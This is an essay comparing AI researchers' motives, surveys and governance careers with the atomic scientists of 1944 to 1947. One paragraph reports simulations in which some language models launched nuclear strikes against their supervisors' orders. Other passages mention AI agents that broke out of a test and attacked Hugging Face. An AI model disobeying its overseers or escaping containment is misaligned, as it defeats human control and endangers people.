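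In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they think is the largest survey of its kind. In the summer of 2024, the team, from University College London, wrote to 99,516 randomly selected people who had recently published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, equal to about 4 percent of the number of people contacted. Of these respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organizations.

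Two thirds of the researchers agreed that those who build AI systems "should be held responsible for the real-world impacts of those systems". Percy Bridgman argued in 1946 that society had no right to demand this of scientists, so most of these researchers seem to disagree with him. But people can accept that society may hold them to account without feeling responsible for anything. Many of the academics may also have been thinking of companies like OpenAI rather than themselves.

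The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Nearly a quarter of the answers were about how people use the technology, such as criminals exploiting it or users trusting it blindly. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. The Franck Report had said in 1945 that scientists could no longer divide responsibility this way.

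Only 3.4 percent of the answers were about human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and another 4 percent were about keeping AI under control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers think of AI as a "normal" technology. The answers aren't quite enough to show this, because respondents could give only one worry. A physicist in 1957 who worried most about fallout could also have been afraid of nuclear war.

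An earlier survey had the opposite problem, because it made respondents take extinction seriously for a moment even if the possibility had never troubled them. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for forecasts, including the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The London team objects that such questions treat researchers as if they could predict the future, and Grace and colleagues also caution that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting.

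The results of both surveys also depend on who replied. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that people who answer tend to be more junior or more eager to be heard. About two thirds of the Chicago scientists voted when Farrington Daniels polled them in July 1945, so his 150 ballots are probably a better guide to opinion in his laboratory than the 4,260 questionnaires are to opinion in AI.

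The London survey is also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the team ran it before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The survey also came two years before AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The 3.4 percent figure may well be higher now, but nobody appears to have asked the question again.

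One survey result is relevant to the replaceability excuse. Just over half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and they were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Overall, four in ten researchers opposed the fastest possible development and 29 percent favored it. We can't tell from the survey whether believing that something will happen anyway makes people more willing to speed it up, or whether people who want it to happen find it comforting to think that nobody can stop it.

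Concern about AI safety was common well before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, 68 percent of whom thought the field should prioritize safety research more. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but minded other military work less, especially logistics. Physicists made a similar distinction in 1986, when thousands refused Star Wars funding but not Pentagon funding in general. But few machine learning researchers changed careers over safety in the years after the survey. Most atomic scientists also stayed in their careers, sharing the campaigners' worries without going to Washington.

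### Who goes into AI governance

Many people who work on AI governance chose it early in their careers because they thought it would do a lot of good. Most do not seem to have had a change of heart after building dangerous models. This way of choosing a job owes much to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours has roots in that movement. Its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that recruiting and supporting people in the field may be the best way for suitable readers to have a social impact. It says they need no specific experience or credentials, but that dedication to the cause is critical. By its count, over a thousand people were working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017.

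Fellowships are a common way into AI governance work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) looks for people "excited to use their careers to shape the lasting implications of AI", according to its *Summer Fellowship 2025*. *Alumni outcomes*, from another program, ERA, quotes a 2024 fellow who found it uplifting to be among people "who want artificial intelligence to benefit humanity". Remorse would be out of place in a recruitment notice, so its absence proves little, but excitement would be an unlikely feeling for someone trying to atone.

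The fellows come from many professions. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a former Intel engineer and a Marine Corps pilot, and the institute's 2024 group included a former foreign affairs analyst for the American government. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* introduces a former Google data scientist who was going to work in Congress. The Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into public service, has taken engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon as saying it moved more than 150 people into technology policy in its first three years.

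Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other fellowship. People tend to do more than one early in their careers, when permanent jobs are scarce, and a senior engineer leaving a frontier developer would have little reason to. Clay included only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he warns that his results are rough.

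Nobody seems to have counted how many entrants to AI governance had ever built a frontier model. The number is probably small, since entrants from other fields, such as a historian or a Marine pilot, are unlikely to have built one, and few of the frontier employees who resigned publicly between 2024 and 2026 went into governance. We know quite a lot about why a handful of prominent people changed direction, but very little about everyone else's motives. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* mentions a survey of 70 people about which arguments had persuaded them to worry about AI, but offers to share the results only privately.

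### The two situations side by side

| | Atomic scientists, 1944 to 1947 | AI researchers, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Only a forecast until August 1945, then two destroyed cities | Some harm already, but the worst is still a forecast |
| Pressure to keep quiet | Wartime secrecy and security files | Confidentiality agreements and company shares |
| The technology | A weapon that worked by July 1945 | A commercial product that keeps improving |
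| The workforce | A few sites under one general | Competing companies, and universities around the world |
| Reasons people usually give | Duty to inform, fear of an arms race, responsibility without blame | Duty to inform, fear of a race between companies, the good a career might do |
| Clear statements of guilt | Few, and mostly decades later | Hardly any so far |

AI researchers can feel guilty even though the catastrophe they fear has not happened. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done something wrong, and he can blame himself for it the next morning. A researcher who believes that his company is risking everybody's lives can blame himself too, whether or not the catastrophe happens. But unlike Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child, he can't yet feel agent-regret over the catastrophe, because it hasn't occurred. After Hiroshima, the atomic scientists could feel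 both guilt and agent-regret.

The AI researchers most closely resemble Franck's Chicago group of June 1945, who were trying to prevent a harm that had not yet happened, rather than the campaigners who went to Washington that autumn. Like the Chicago group, they have to persuade people of a danger that nobody has seen. After August 1945 the physicists could point to two ruined cities, and even then they failed to get international control. AI researchers can point to the attack on Hugging Face, which did real harm but wasn't very frightening to most people.

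The two groups also had different things to lose. The Army kept Szilard's petition secret until 1958, and Rotblat could not tell his friends why he was leaving. Jacob Coxon announced his reasons publicly the day he resigned. His former employers could not have stopped him as the Army stopped Szilard, but a frontier developer can make speaking up expensive. An employee with valuable shares may keep quiet, or may find it easier to believe that the work is safe, whereas the physicists had no shares in the bomb. Money also gives AI researchers a reason for guilt that the physicists lacked, as Coxon's phrase "blood money" suggests. But an engineer who is already rich can afford to quit.

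By 1946 the bomb was finished, so a physicist could return to his university and campaign against nuclear weapons without having to keep deciding whether to build them. An AI researcher who stays at a frontier developer faces that decision repeatedly, because each new model is more capable than the last. This is more like the position of scientists at Los Alamos after the German surrender, when Robert Wilson and Richard Feynman kept working and later blamed themselves for not having stopped to think. Employees of the frontier developers have less excuse for not thinking about whether to continue, because colleagues keep resigning publicly and urging them to consider it.

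Technical knowledge also goes out of date when the product keeps improving. In 1945 the physicists could tell the public that other countries would have the bomb within a few years and that there was no good defense, and both statements held up for a long time. A year after leaving a frontier AI developer, a researcher may know little more about its newest models than an attentive outsider does. If AI researchers have a duty to inform the public, they have to do it quickly or find a way to stay informed.

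The size of the field makes it harder for AI researchers to take a common position. Delegates from the wartime laboratories could meet in one room and more or less represent the people who understood the bomb. The London team found 165,226 people who had published AI papers over about four years, most of whom had presumably never worked on a frontier model. Expecting all of them to feel guilty about superintelligence would be as odd as expecting everyone who worked at Oak Ridge to feel guilty about the bomb. But everyone in AI can read what the frontier developers say they are trying to build, while hardly anyone at Oak Ridge knew what the plant was for.

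The two groups also differ in what they expect informing the public to achieve. The London team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), says that AI researchers tend to think the public's main problem is ignorance. It also says that they want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that people may help decide how to use AI but researchers should decide what to build. The campaigners of 1946 also assumed that people who learned the facts would agree with them, but they at least asked the public to help decide who should control the technology. Coxon and the signers of "A Right to Warn" are closer to the campaigners than to their own profession on this point.

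Hardly any of the atomic scientists chose a career for its expected effect. Frank von Hippel came closest when he left particle physics, partly because the field would do just as well without him. People who choose this way ask how much better things would go if they took a job than if the next applicant did. They use replaceability to plan their careers rather than as an excuse, with the great advantage that they can act before anything has gone wrong.

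The weakness of this reasoning is that it can justify almost any job, including the jobs worried people keep at Anthropic. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the places its alumni have gone, as well as governments and think tanks. Some of them are probably doing good there. But a person who felt guilty about the race would find it harder to join, and guilt may be the safer motive because people are harder to argue out of it.

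### Copying the atomic scientists

AI researchers have been reading about the bomb for years. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes conference sessions, beginning in 2009, that compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, had earlier studied Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war and concluded that their success was limited or ambiguous at best.

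People who know a story well tend to tell their own in the same terms, which makes the two groups' motives harder to compare. If an engineer who has read about Szilard says he has a duty to warn humanity, his statement is not independent evidence that AI researchers naturally feel as the physicists did, because he may be repeating what he read. Sacrifices, such as giving up company shares, are better evidence because people are unlikely to make them just to sound like Szilard.

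Some researchers want to copy the physicists' actions as well as their words. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is not ready for military AI, so AI researchers will have to help lead the work of adapting it. They cite the Pugwash conferences as a model. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that grew out of research at Hanford, but the views in the paper are their own.

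Researchers have run experiments in which language models played the leaders of rival countries. In one study, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. These were simulations, and no government is known to have given a language model such power. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that two countries could sign a treaty in good faith and still be unable to trust each other's machines.

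Fujimoto and Benz's account of verification shows why Pugwash will be hard to copy. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Each side could check the result without relying on the other's word. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system will behave safely, and researchers who study how the models reason internally do not yet agree on what counts as proof. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring how much computing power goes into military AI, which inspectors can at least measure.

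They argue that AI researchers have technical knowledge that diplomats lack, which is much the same reason Hans Bethe went to Geneva in 1958. They do not ask their colleagues to atone for anything. They admit that the political prospects are poor, since New START had expired a few months before they presented the paper. They also point to the treaty banning biological weapons as a warning. Decades of talks have failed to produce inspections for it, because biological research goes on all over the world, involves private companies and has peaceful uses. They think military AI will probably be even harder to inspect.

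### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many writers think the comparison with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and summarized the usual objections. AI has uses across the whole economy, while a bomb is only a weapon. Enriched uranium is hard to make and possible to detect, but anyone can copy a trained model. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. AI has also not caused a disaster like Hiroshima that would make everyone agree about the danger.

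Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it doesn't hold. It can give people a vocabulary for describing a race, show them what not to try, and make bold proposals respectable. Two studies in the review draw lessons that don't depend on AI being like plutonium. One concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead. The other finds that Soviet spies got the main secrets out of Los Alamos despite its security, and infers that an AI project hoping to get well ahead in secret and then take its time over safety would not have much time.

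This is a good reply, but her method makes it easier to give. She included only works that discussed nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so most of the people she reviewed had already found the comparison useful. Someone who studied the bomb's history and found no lessons for AI would have been less likely to write such a paper.

A more cynical objection is that the comparison flatters the companies. It casts the people who build AI as new Oppenheimers, and von Neumann's remark about confessing guilt to claim credit fits them rather well. OpenAI's leaders themselves called in 2023 for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few technology leaders dominate the public debate, and recommend skepticism toward anyone with a financial or political stake in how dangerous or wonderful AI appears.

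The skepticism is sensible, especially toward chief executives, but it applies less well to people who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose most of his family's wealth, and Coxon gave up shares in a company that was about to go public. People who wanted to advertise their former employers' products would be unlikely to risk or give up that much money. A company can also profit from a true claim, as drug companies do when people believe that infections are dangerous.

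Others say that the comparison exaggerates what AI can do. In one survey of 475 members of a large AI association, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Such answers go out of date quickly, and the people closest to the newest models may be better placed to judge what AI can do, though they also have the most to gain from judging it favorably. A comparison of motives, however, doesn't depend on who is right. The physicists feared a German bomb that did not exist, and their fear still explains why they joined the Manhattan Project. Similarly, an engineer who wrongly believes that AI could kill everyone may leave his job for the same reasons as one who is right, though he has less of a duty to warn the public.

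Another complaint is that people thinking about the end of the world overlook the harm AI is already doing. In the London survey, misinformation and lost jobs each worried more researchers than extinction did. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4 percent of men. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam contrasts these everyday worries with years of headlines about doom. Some people who use the nuclear comparison deserve the complaint, but nuclear history gives no reason to ignore present harms. Pauling and Rotblat campaigned against fallout that was already reaching people, and the 1963 treaty did more to solve this than any other part of the nuclear problem. Some of the studies Hatz reviewed likewise draw on nuclear power regulation for ways to report accidents and decide who should pay for them.

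### The institutions they founded

The university centers for arms control appeared at least 25 years after Hiroshima. Their counterparts in AI were founded before powerful models existed, so regret over those models can't explain why they were founded. GovAI began at Yale in 2016, published its first research agenda in 2018 and became an independent nonprofit in 2021, according to GovAI (2026). Stuart Russell also founded his center at Berkeley in 2016, seven years before Hinton left Google.

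Doty's center at Harvard and GovAI both train fellows, publish research and send people into government. GovAI alumni also started the Safe AI Forum, which holds international dialogues on AI safety and is the closest equivalent to Pugwash in AI. Pugwash brought together people who could explain their governments' positions and sometimes change them, but a dialogue on AI also has to reach the companies, which might not feel bound by anything governments or scientists agreed.

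AI institutions have a harder time being independent of the people they study. The American government built the bomb, so the Ford Foundation's money let the university centers criticize the builder without depending on it. In AI the builders are companies, and their money reaches the field by several routes. Many fellows will look to these companies for jobs. According to GovAI, Trajectory Labs, another organization its alumni founded, builds safety tests for frontier developers and practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Better tests make models safer, but a practice environment can also make them more capable. Even Coxon's promised gift of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organizations would give those organizations an interest in the company's success until they sold the shares.

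The university centers did much of their best work from public information, since anyone who knows the physics can calculate how a missile will fly. No similar calculation shows what an AI model can do, so an outsider studying an unreleased model needs access that only the company can give. Even an independent evaluator like the one Joe Benton joined needs this access. A group that depends on it may hesitate to publish something that would make the company withdraw it.
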